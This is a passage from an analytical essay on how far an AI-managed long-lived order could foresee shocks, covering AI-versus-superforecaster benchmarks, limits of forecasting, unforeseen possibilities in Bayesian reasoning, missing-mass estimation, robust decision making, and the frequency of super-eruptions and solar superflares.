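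The Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped to run, provides one useful comparison of accuracy at different horizons. Most of its questions looked one to six months ahead. Tetlock calls its small group of unusually accurate participants superforecasters. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% about as often as random guesses would be. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance that far ahead, and roughly as well as they did at 125 days.

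The better forecasters still had skill at time horizons where the others had none. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods, though he says nobody can know. The finding is probably the most encouraging evidence for MacAskill's expectation that advanced AI could forecast further ahead.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

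AI systems have recently caught up with good human forecasters, or come very close. The ForecastBench benchmark scores both on questions about future events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgement than the benchmark's other half, which it generates automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

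In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, mainly objects that the human scores all come from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and facing new questions. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters hardly revised their answers and worked largely alone, although experiments show that teams outperform individuals. It also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy the current market price, which the benchmark showed to forecasters. One model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

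Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested what the market questions measure by comparing each entry with the market price it had been given. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price. None demonstrably did better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On an index where answering 50% to everything scores 50, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price scored 70.9.

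The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But parity means only that the best AI system and the best people each improved by about the same small amount on a price that thousands of other people had helped to set. An order that replaced those people with copies of one AI system might have no such price to start from.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a competition, FutureEval, that avoids both problems. It recruits professional forecasters each season and hides their answers from the AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. A gap of 0.26 points is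 therefore about the difference between saying 50% and 50.1%, and is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, equivalent to the professionals saying 61% where the bots said 50%.

Individual professionals still did a little better, and four of the ten beat every bot. Adding more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals. In Tetlock's study, by contrast, averaging more people's forecasts usually improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. Averaging works when the forecasters are reasonably good and make different mistakes. An order could run millions of copies of its best forecaster and gain very little, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

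Some former sceptics now accept that language models have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdraws his view from a year earlier that the models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

All of this evidence concerns the near future. The questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 season, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, all had answers by May. New ForecastBench entries get a provisional ranking after about ten days and a full one after 50. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so their scores so far cover at most about two and a half years ahead. None of the headline comparisons separates near questions from distant ones, so we can't tell from them whether AI systems lose accuracy faster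 or more slowly than people do as forecasts reach further ahead.

### Whether forecasting has a ceiling

If AI systems have reached the human level, they may soon go well past it or may stop slightly above it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that much of the remaining error is irreducible because the events depend partly on chance. Results so far fit their prediction, although the bots' rapid gains since mid-2025 make it less certain.

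Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, reaches a similar conclusion from a 2010 experiment in which he and his co-authors compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and cinema takings. The markets were only slightly better. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues from this result that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. A match between two top teams is close to a coin toss, and there is little left to know once a forecaster has allowed for home advantage. Reeves expects AI to become vastly superhuman at most tasks, but not at forecasting.

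He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had described people and AI systems as statistically tied in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Alexander replied on the same blog with *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), and gave odds of about 70–30 that AI will far surpass the best people. He mainly argues that sport is a misleading example. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest with a known winner. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than the score for guessing 50% every time. On Metaculus, where many questions are about geopolitics, professionals beat the same guess by 0.13.

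Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated the point about evenly matched teams and repeated the football analysis using only games between a winning team and a losing one. The markets' advantage over a simple model based on past results was still small. That result weakens Alexander's explanation, but it doesn't justify generalising from sport to politics, and the Metaculus figures are direct evidence against doing so.

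To estimate how much room is left, Astral Codex Ten uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. Alexander then borrows the size of the possible improvement from elsewhere:

| Assumed improvement over the best people | Highest AI score | What the AI would say when a market says 50% and the event will happen |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the step from simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
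| As large as the step from professional forecasters to the best forecasting team | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the gap between the best people and the best chess programs | 85 | 62% |

These analogies are rough, as Alexander says himself, and the comparison with chess is the weakest. Chess has no hidden information or luck, so we can't use the large gap between people and machines there to estimate how much of politics depends on luck. The other two rows give the size of past improvements, which doesn't establish where improvement must stop.

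Kaj Sotala, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, had taken a position close to Alexander's in a 2017 paper, *How feasible is the rapid development of artificial superintelligence?* He accepted that prediction has limits but thought AI could improve substantially on human experts through better simulation and pattern recognition.

Reeves and Alexander disagree less than their headlines suggest. Even in the most optimistic row of Alexander's table, when a market gives an event a 50% chance and the event happens, the AI forecaster would on average have given it only 62%. Reeves limits his claim to the next couple of years and concedes in a footnote that it may not hold for an actual superintelligence, so his argument can't establish a permanent ceiling on forecasting. But the premise that some shocks will be unforeseen requires only a ceiling somewhere below perfect foresight, and Alexander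 agrees that there is one.

The limit on how far ahead anyone could forecast probably depends on the subject. Alexander suggests that some long-range questions involve almost no luck. He thinks a genius who fully understood AI and economics could know nearly everything relevant to whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. This seems too strong, since the genius would also have to foresee laws and wars that affect the answer. But the general idea fits Tetlock's results, in which better knowledge helped a great deal with forecasts about nuclear weapons and not at all with forecasts about borders. An AI-managed order might foresee slow pressures, such as an ageing population or a shrinking aquifer, much further ahead than people can, and still be surprised by a secession.

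### A toy model of skill and distance

A simple calculation shows why greater accuracy need not bring a much longer view. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let skill be the share of the base-rate forecast's error that a forecaster removes, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the base rate. Suppose that skill declines with the time ahead, *t*, as

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀e^(−*t*/τ),

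where *S*₀ is skill at very short range and τ is the time in which skill falls to about 37% of its starting value. If a forecast is worth having only while skill is at least *m*, the forecast horizon is

*T* = τ ln(*S*₀/*m*).

Doubling the initial skill adds 0.69τ to the horizon, regardless of its original length, while doubling τ doubles the horizon. In the table, the forecaster starts with a skill of 0.4 and stops being useful once it falls to 0.05.

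| Change | Initial skill *S*₀ | τ | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 10 years | 21 years |
| Twice the initial skill | 0.8 | 10 years | 28 years |
| Perfect initial skill | 1 | 10 years | 30 years |
| Twice τ | 0.4 | 20 years | 42 years |

The logarithm has the same effect here as in the formula for chaotic systems. Since skill can't exceed 1, a forecaster that improved only at short range would never see more than 30 years ahead in this example. A forecaster with the original initial skill would need a τ of about 480 years to see a thousand years ahead.

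A forecaster can lengthen τ by finding causes that change slowly, as the nuclear specialists apparently did. But τ also depends on how fast the world changes, so an order could lengthen it by keeping society from changing. The stagnation that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider would protect an order's values and also improve its forecasts, at least of shocks that come from within society.

Neither number can be estimated from present data. ForecastBench and FutureEval compare AI systems with people or market prices, on questions chosen because they would soon have clear answers. Skill at predicting quarterly car deliveries may be a poor guide to *S*₀ for coups or financial collapses, and a score that depends partly on a market price does not measure the forecaster's own *S*₀.

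Tetlock's scores are the only ones here that cover decades, so they are the best available for estimating τ. In the table of Brier scores, the nuclear specialists removed about two-thirds of the base-rate error at 10 years and half at 25, which would make τ about 50 years. The same calculation for borders gives about 13 years. Both estimates are extremely uncertain. The published scores are rounded to two decimal places, and that rounding alone would allow a τ for the nuclear specialists of anything from a few decades to a few centuries. The five-year scores also don't fit an exponential decline, which would have given both groups their largest advantage over the base rate at that distance. Instead, the nuclear specialists had no measurable advantage at five years, and the border forecasters had about the same advantage as at ten.

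No comparable figures exist for AI systems, which have not been forecasting for long enough. Researchers could produce a first estimate of τ for an AI forecaster by training a model only on text written before 1997 and asking it the questions Tetlock gave his participants. A current model would not work because its training data includes the outcomes, such as North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. The estimate would be based on 61 questions and a single run of history.

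## Events nobody has conceived of

Forecasting tournaments can test forecasters only on questions that somebody has thought to ask. A shock can catch an order unprepared because nobody had thought of it, and a forecaster's record on ordinary questions gives little indication of how often that will happen.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose an AI planner decides how much grain an order should store. If the climate is stable and centuries of records show a severe drought about once every 50 years, the planner can use those odds to calculate the amount.

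In 1921 the economist Frank Knight contrasted calculable risks like this one with cases where nobody has a sound basis for assigning a probability. Suppose farmers switch to a new variety of wheat. The planner knows that the harvest may be good, poor or a complete failure, but has no records from which to work out the odds.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), from the research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main causes fit together, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. The planner would face deep uncertainty if the climate were changing, experts disagreed about how rainfall would respond, and citizens disagreed about how much to give up now to prevent a famine in 80 years.

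In all these cases the planner can describe what might go wrong. Now suppose that an unfamiliar mould can spread between granaries through the machinery that moves the grain, and that nobody has ever imagined this. The mould is an unknown unknown, and the planner has given it no probability of its own. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*. On their definition, people are aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in a decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further.

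People can fail to conceive of an event because they overlook it or because they lack the necessary concepts. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist in 1920s Australia who wants to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus and doesn't consider that the moth might also eat native plants. The real moth destroyed the cactus, but some similar introductions went badly. Early industrialists could not have listed global warming as a risk, because the science did not exist. A more capable AI should overlook far less. Missing concepts are a harder problem, because the AI would have to make the relevant discovery before the shock arrived.

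### Why Bayesian reasoning has trouble with the unconceived

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a hypothesis outside the set has none, and evidence cannot give it any. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the economists Karni and Vierø describe a Bayesian's universe as one that only shrinks, because new information can rule possibilities out but never add any.

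Meanwhile, the reasoner may become confident of something false. Suppose the planner blames every grain shortage on severe drought, and considers it equally likely that such droughts come on average every 50 years or every 20. The mould then causes shortages three years running. Three shortages in a row are (50/20)³, or about 16, times as likely if droughts come every 20 years, so the planner raises its probability for that hypothesis from 50% to 94%. It then builds more granaries of the same design, where the mould can spoil even more grain.

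Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", with a probability of perhaps 5% would be of little help to the planner. To revise that figure, the planner would need to know how likely three shortages are if something else is going on, but "something else" is too vague to imply any number or to indicate what to build. Steele and Stefánsson add that a catch-all covering every remaining possibility makes sense only relative to a complete set of possibilities, which a planner with limited awareness does not have.

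In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious remedy, treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis. If some program describes the world correctly, the hypotheses include it. But no computer can carry out the full calculation, so any real system, however intelligent, has to use an approximation that may leave out the correct program.

### How probabilities should change after a discovery

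Karni and Vierø start from the actions available to a decision-maker and their possible consequences. A possible state of the world specifies which consequence would follow from each action. With two actions and two consequences there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, while discovering a third action instead raises it to 2³ = 8.

For Europeans, syphilis was a new consequence of an old activity, sex. The nuclear chain reaction was a new action with familiar consequences, electricity and explosions. People can also discover an unsuspected link between a known action and a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water.

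According to Karni and Vierø's rule, a newly discovered possibility should take probability from the old ones in proportion to what they had. If *P* is the probability before the discovery and *P*⁺ the probability after it, then for any two old possibilities *A* and *B* that exclude each other and had some probability,

*P*(*A*)/*P*(*B*) = *P*⁺(*A*)/*P*⁺(*B*).

Suppose the planner gave drought a 60% probability of having caused a recent shortage, flooding 30% and insects 10%. If it learns of the mould and gives it 20%, the others fall to 48%, 24% and 8%. The planner keeps what it had learned about the relative likelihood of the original three causes, but the rule doesn't determine whether the mould should get 20% or 2%. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the approach to discoveries that also rule out states people had thought possible.

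Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails in general. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to the two simply being good friends, and this change is not irrational. Similarly, if the grain planner had suspected flooding mainly because the shortage followed a wet year, and the mould thrives in damp conditions, the probability of flooding should fall by more than its proportional share.

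A defender of the rule could reply that the planner first becomes aware of the mould, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then learns something from it, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson consider this an artificial way to save the rule. The dispute matters little for an order that has to plan, because the ratios end up different on either account. The order can rely on the old ratios only when the discovery has no bearing on the comparison, and it can't check that in advance.

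### Expecting to be surprised

People can expect to become aware of new possibilities without knowing what those will be. Steele and Stefánsson compare this to defensive driving, which limits the damage from potholes the driver can't see. They suggest including a modest catch-all in the decision to represent whatever the decision-maker suspects is missing from the list of possibilities, rather than everything else that could happen. Past experience gives a rough idea of its probability and of how good or bad the surprises might be. Decision-makers have more reason to expect surprises when an action is unprecedented or a situation is very complex.

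The main example is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A government might favour the plan under every outcome it can describe and still reasonably reject it. Suppose, for illustration, that the outcomes it can describe have a total probability of 90% and an average value of +10, while those it cannot describe have a total probability of 10% and an average value of −100. The plan's expected value is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

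Steele and Stefánsson also propose a principle they call Awareness Reflection. If you expect only your awareness to grow, your present probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities you think you may have afterwards. A bookmaker could offer someone who breaks this principle a series of bets that each look fair but together are certain to lose money.

They illustrate it with a forecast of 40% for sun, 40% for cloud and 20% for weather you have not thought of. You might expect that identifying the missing kind is equally likely to move sun and cloud to 60% and 20% or to 20% and 60%. The average for each is still 40%, so the forecast satisfies the principle even though you are certain that the ratio of sun to cloud will change. A planner can therefore know that a discovery will change its estimates without having a reason to change them now.

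### Estimating the chance of a new kind of shock

Statisticians can put a number on the catch-all by estimating the "missing mass", the probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet recorded. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this approach to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives the Good–Turing estimate as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of events observed. If an order has recorded 200 shocks, and 20 kinds of shock have each occurred only once, the estimate is 20/200, or 10%.

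This works because we can treat a shock drawn at random from the record as if it had not happened yet. It would be of an unseen kind only if no other shock in the record was of the same kind, which is true of 20 of the 200. If kind *j* has probability *p*ⱼ, the expected number of kinds seen once in *n* events is *n* times the sum of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)^(*n*−1) over all kinds. Dividing by *n* gives exactly the probability that one event is of a kind missing from the other *n* − 1.

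The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates that, for a record of *n* shocks, its average squared error can be as large as about 0.61/*n*. With 200 shocks, that is a typical error of up to about 5.5 percentage points, so a true figure of 5% or 15% would be unsurprising. Guaranteeing a typical error no larger than 0.1 percentage points would take a record of about 610,000 shocks.

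Very small probabilities are a particular problem for an order meant to last a million years. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof that, without assumptions about the source of the events, no method can reliably estimate the missing mass to within a small proportion of its true value. If no kind of shock appears exactly once in the record, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but the true chance of a new kind of shock could still be far above one in a million.

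The result also depends on what counts as a kind. Sorting the 200 shocks into "natural" and "human" would probably leave no kind that occurred only once and so give an estimated chance of zero for a new kind, while treating every shock as unique would give 100%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the many results on missing mass concern only the total probability of unseen events. They don't give the probability of any particular unseen event or estimate how much harm it would do.

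All of this assumes that shocks are independent draws from one fixed source. Real shocks are not independent, since a war can bring famine and disease. The source also changes, because new technology creates new kinds of shock. No record from before computer networks existed could have contained a cyberattack. Suppose a fifth of future shocks will come from technology introduced after the record ended, and the 10% estimate holds for the rest. The chance that the next shock is of a new kind is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, but nothing in the record would show that 10% is too low.

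The urn also helps explain the appeal of reverse Bayesianism. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the rule to sampling, where it implies that drawing a novel object leaves the relative likelihoods of the familiar objects unchanged. This makes sense for an urn, since drawing a green ball gives no information about whether red balls are more common than blue ones. In a society, however, a new kind of shock may show that familiar shocks had different causes than everyone assumed. An order that stopped changing would be more like an urn, but its natural environment would still change, and records of even the familiar natural hazards are short.

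### Surviving a shock without naming it

Stores and spare copies can carry an order through a shock that nobody has conceived of. If the shock causes a food shortage, stored grain feeds people as well as it would after a drought. The outcome depends on whether the planner has prepared for the shock's effects, and there may be far fewer kinds of effect than kinds of cause.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends robust decision making, a RAND method that tests plans against many possible futures instead of building one around a best-estimate forecast. In the procedure described in the 2003 book by Lempert and colleagues, analysts write a program that generates hundreds to millions of plausible futures and run each candidate strategy through them. They look for a strategy with low regret in nearly all the futures, where regret is the gap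 between its result and that of the best available strategy in the same future. They then have the computer search for cases where the strategy fails, and revise it. The strategies that do best usually adapt to new information.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution in the 21st century. A fixed target for pollution relative to output failed in futures where meeting it was very expensive. They then tried a "Safety Valve" strategy that relaxes the target if the annual cost exceeds 1% of a region's output. It had high regret in only 51 of the 2,278 futures they sampled, or about 2%. That share is not a probability of failure, so they calculated what a policymaker would have to believe to reject the strategy, which was that each of the 51 bad futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others.

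Lempert and colleagues also asked RAND experts to think of surprises that would defeat Safety Valve. The experts proposed a sudden advance in technology, a global epidemic, and a future generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing familiar to us. None of these changed the conclusion, although the technological surprise cut the required ratio from nearly ten to about five. They concede that the experts could undoubtedly have found more damaging surprises if they had had more time or rewritten the model more extensively.

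Somebody had to think of each of these surprises and program it before the computer could test it, so the method is still limited to what people can imagine. Its designers hope that one of the many futures will be close enough to whatever happens, which is often reasonable. If the model includes the loss of half a year's grain, the order is in effect prepared for an unforeseen mould that destroys that much.

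General reserves therefore protect well against loss and scarcity, though they take resources to maintain. They protect poorly against a shock that damages the reserves themselves. Suppose an order has five granaries of the same design, each with a 1% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 10 billion. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mould that ruins every granary of that design raises the chance of losing everything to about 1 in 1,000, and a sixth granary of the same design would make almost no difference. Using several designs would help even if the planner had never thought of mould, but only if the designs happened to differ in the feature that let the mould spread.

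Reserves also help little if the shock damages the planner's reasoning. Faulty sensors might report that spoiled granaries are full, or every copy of the planner might misread the evidence in the same way, so a majority vote among the copies would confirm the mistake. A discovery might even undermine the concepts used to define the order's goals. Adaptive strategies are vulnerable to such failures because they depend on noticing that something has gone wrong. Safety Valve, for example, works only if somebody measures the costs correctly.

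It therefore seems safe to assume that some shocks will be unforeseen, at least in an order that keeps changing, but the order could handle many of them just by releasing grain from its reserves. If a shock persists, the reserves only give the order time to find out what is wrong. If its basic rules specify how grain must be stored or which systems may judge the evidence, the order may have to change those rules before the grain runs out.

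## Rare natural disasters and the shortness of the record

An order that relies on reserves has to decide how large to make them. It can count past droughts, but nobody alive has seen a super-eruption, and astronomers have observed solar flares for less than two centuries. The largest natural disasters are usually the rarest, so the order would have the least evidence about the events it most needs to prepare for.

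### What quiet years can prove

Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* of happening every year, and *n* years pass without one. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or approximately e^(−*pn*). It falls to 5% when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Statisticians therefore use a "rule of three": after *n* years without the disaster, the 95% upper bound on its yearly probability is 3/*n*.

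Five thousand years of written history without a particular disaster put its probability below about 1 in 1,700 per year. Ruling out a probability above one in a million per year would take three million years without the disaster, roughly ten times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. For an order to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the hazards that could end it must have a combined probability of no more than 7 in 10 million per year. Showing that even one hazard was below that level would take more than four million years without it.

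The true probability may be far lower than 3/*n*, since a physically impossible disaster would also be absent from the record. The rule also assumes that the rate never changes and that the event would have left a trace. Greater intelligence can't change this arithmetic, but it can add years of observation by studying older rock and ice or by watching many similar objects at once.

### Return periods and heavy tails

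Geologists often express the frequency of a disaster as a return period, the average wait for an event of at least a given size. For rare events this is roughly 1 divided by the yearly probability. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, warn that non-experts may find return periods very misleading. If the return period is 17,000 years, the chance of at least one event in that time is 63%, not 100%, and the chance in any one century is about 0.6%.

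A long gap since the last volcanic eruption does not make the next one more likely. *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth* (Papale, 2018) found that the waits between eruptions of similar size follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of an eruption does not depend on the time since the last one. Bristol University's Cabot Institute quotes Rougier making the same point about the past 20,000 years, which have had no super-eruption. With a return period of 17,000 years, the chance of no super-eruption in 20,000 years is 31%.

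The order also has to know how large the worst event will be. For many kinds of disaster, sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme sizes falls off slowly. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is larger than *x* is

*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*x*₀/*x*)^*α*,

where *x*₀ is the smallest size counted and a lower *α* means a heavier tail. If one event happens each year, the number expected to exceed *x* in *n* years is *n*(*x*₀/*x*)^*α*. Setting this equal to 1 gives the size that the order should expect to see exceeded once, *x*₀*n*^(1/*α*). Lengthening the span from *n* to *m* years therefore multiplies that size by (*m*/*n*)^(1/*α*). (This is a typical largest event. The strict mathematical average of the largest event is infinite when *α* is 1 or less.)

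| Distribution of sizes | Growth in the typical largest event from 10,000 to 1 million years |
|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve), measured from the average | 1.3 times |
| Exponential | 1.5 times |
| Pareto, *α* = 2 | 10 times |
| Pareto, *α* = 1 | 100 times |

An order that prepared for twice the worst event in its first 10,000 years would be safe for a million years in the first two cases, and badly unprepared in the others. Papale estimates an *α* of about 0.95 for the volume of explosive eruptions, close to the value in the bottom row. When *α* is below 1, even the average volume never settles, because each new giant eruption shifts it.

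Natural disasters have a maximum size. A volcano, for example, can't erupt more magma than it holds. Rougier and colleagues set the upper limit for eruptions at magnitude 9.3, just above the largest known explosive eruption, at 9.2. Each whole step on this scale is a tenfold increase in erupted mass, so the limit is about 20 times the size of the smallest super-eruption. An order could build for the limit if it were confident where the limit was, but published estimates of the largest possible solar flare differ several-fold.

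### Super-eruptions

A super-eruption has a magnitude of 8 or more, which means it ejects at least a trillion tonnes of material. In 2004 Ben Mason and colleagues estimated the return period at between 45,000 and 714,000 years, using 42 such eruptions from the past 36 million years. Rougier and colleagues put it at 17,000 years, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000.

Rougier and colleagues used only the 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years in a newer database, and corrected for two faults. Geologists had often rounded magnitudes to whole numbers, and in 163 cases had used a coarser scale that rounds down. Older eruptions were also missing, because erosion had removed the evidence or later deposits had buried it. For each size below magnitude 7.5, they kept only the recent period in which the record looked complete, then fitted a smooth curve through all the sizes.

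The curve matters because the database has only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5. Rougier and colleagues expected about twelve from the trend in smaller eruptions, so they concluded that several were still undiscovered and allowed for this in the model. They say the evidence is slender for moving eruptions between size classes, and acknowledge that smaller eruptions would be a poor guide to super-eruptions if the two had different mechanisms.

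Papale, publishing the same year, used the databases without correction. His rate for the largest class implies a return period of about 78,000 years, well outside the other team's interval. The two studies measure size differently, which may partly explain the disagreement. But Papale also warns that events occurring at random naturally form clusters separated by long pauses, and that researchers can mistake the pauses for missing eruptions. Rougier and colleagues had interpreted the pauses as missing eruptions. A return period of 17,000 years would imply about 120 eruptions of the largest class in the slightly more than two million years that Papale's record covers. The record contains fewer than 30, so either geologists have missed about three-quarters of them or the true rate is lower.

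Ice cores provide a partly independent check, because large eruptions leave sulphate in the snow. In *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023) counted 678 large sulphate peaks in an Antarctic core, or 3.4 per thousand years, for eruptions of roughly magnitude 6.5 or more. This falls within the interval of 1.6 to 4.3 around the 2.75 given by Rougier's curve. For magnitude 7 and above, the paper's text gives a rate that also matches, although the count in its abstract implies about half that rate. The comparison does not extend to magnitude 8, where the disagreement lies.

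The core also shows that an eruption's size is an imperfect guide to the damage it does. Toba, in Indonesia, was the largest eruption of the past 100,000 years, at magnitude 9.1. The largest sulphate peak that could have come from Toba ranks only 16th in the core, so several smaller eruptions may have cooled the climate more.

An order meant to last a million years would face about 59 super-eruptions if the return period is 17,000 years. To have an even chance of surviving all of them, its probability of failing at each must be no more than 1.2%. That limit would be 0.4% at the short end of Rougier's interval, 3.3% at the long end, and about 5% at Papale's rate. The order would need much stronger defences under some of these estimates than under others, and a better forecaster could not determine which estimate is right without more geological evidence.

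### Solar storms and superflares

In 2012 researchers found a sudden increase in radioactive carbon in the ring a Japanese cedar grew in 775. Early explanations included a supernova and a gamma-ray burst. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026) reviews the evidence that the cause was a storm of energetic particles from the Sun, about a hundred times as intense as the strongest in modern records. Researchers had thought the modern storms were near the limit of what the Sun could produce. They now know of seven such extreme storms and two candidates in the past 15,000 years, or about one every 1,500 years.

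Nobody at the time seems to have noticed these storms, because the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field protect people on the ground. A similar storm today could destroy most satellites at once. An AI-managed order may thus be vulnerable to a hazard that was harmless to every earlier society and that nobody suspected until 2012.

Superflares, bursts of radiation far larger than any flare observed on the Sun, are a related danger. To estimate how often the Sun might produce one, Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, used four years of brightness measurements from the Kepler space telescope for 56,450 stars. Together these amount to about 220,000 years of observing a single star. The team looked for sudden brightening in at least two consecutive half-hour exposures, then located each flash in the images to exclude flares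 on background stars.

Astronomers found 2,889 superflares on 2,527 stars. Flares above 10^34 erg, about as much energy as the Sun emits in three seconds, happened 0.00863 times per star per year, or once every 116 years on each star. The largest solar flare of the space age released less than a tenth of that energy. The statistical uncertainty in the rate is only about 2%, but earlier and later estimates differ from it by far more.

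| Basis of the estimate, for flares of about 10^34 erg or more | Return period | Expected number in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler stars, 2012 and 2013 studies | 800 years | 1,250 |
| Kepler stars, 2015 study | 500 years | 2,000 |
| Kepler stars, 2021 study | 6,000 years | 170 |
| Kepler stars, 2024 study | 116 years | 8,600 |
| X-ray records of solar flares, extrapolated to larger sizes | At least 1 million years | At most 1 |

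Most of the disagreement among the Kepler studies is about which stars resemble the Sun. Earlier researchers included only stars whose rotation period they could measure, to exclude young, fast-spinning stars. But the standard method would recover the Sun's rotation period in only about 3% of cases, so this rule excludes most Sun-like stars. In *Comparing the Sun to Sun-like stars*, Herbst, Amazo-Gómez and Papaioannou (2025) re-examined 265 flaring stars from the 2021 study and considered only one directly comparable to the present Sun. Their criticism applies to the low 2021 estimate. The researchers in the 2024 study kept stars with unknown rotation periods. As a check, they repeated the count using only stars about as steady as the Sun and got almost the same result.

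The high estimate has weaknesses too. About 30% of the flaring stars are known to have a companion star, which might produce or trigger the flares. Vasilyev and colleagues also acknowledge that flaring stars may differ from the others in some way they did not measure. A rough calculation makes this a serious possibility. If every star flared at the same rate, the 2,889 flares would have fallen on about 2,820 stars. They fell on 2,527, which is close to the number expected if a fifth of the stars produced all the flares. This is only a hint, because flares are easier to detect on some stars than on others, which would also concentrate the recorded flares on fewer stars. But if a minority of stars do produce most of the flares, the Sun may belong to the majority that hardly ever flare. Gonzalez (2025), in *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context*, lists a low superflare rate among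 the Sun's unusual properties.

We can't yet settle the question from the Sun's own history. Even if the Sun produced a superflare every 116 years on average, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing none in 60 years of observation. Tree rings and ice cover a much longer period and show far fewer than one particle storm per century, but it may be rare for superflares to produce such storms.

### Whether survivors see a fair sample

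Some disasters would have left nobody to study the record. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people therefore underestimate how often the deadliest disasters happen. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *P* in some period and that observers would survive it with probability *Q*. The share of surviving worlds with the catastrophe in their past is

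*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, about 9% of survivors have a catastrophe in their records. Survivors who took their records at face value would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. If *Q* is zero, no survivor has a catastrophe on record, however dangerous the world is.

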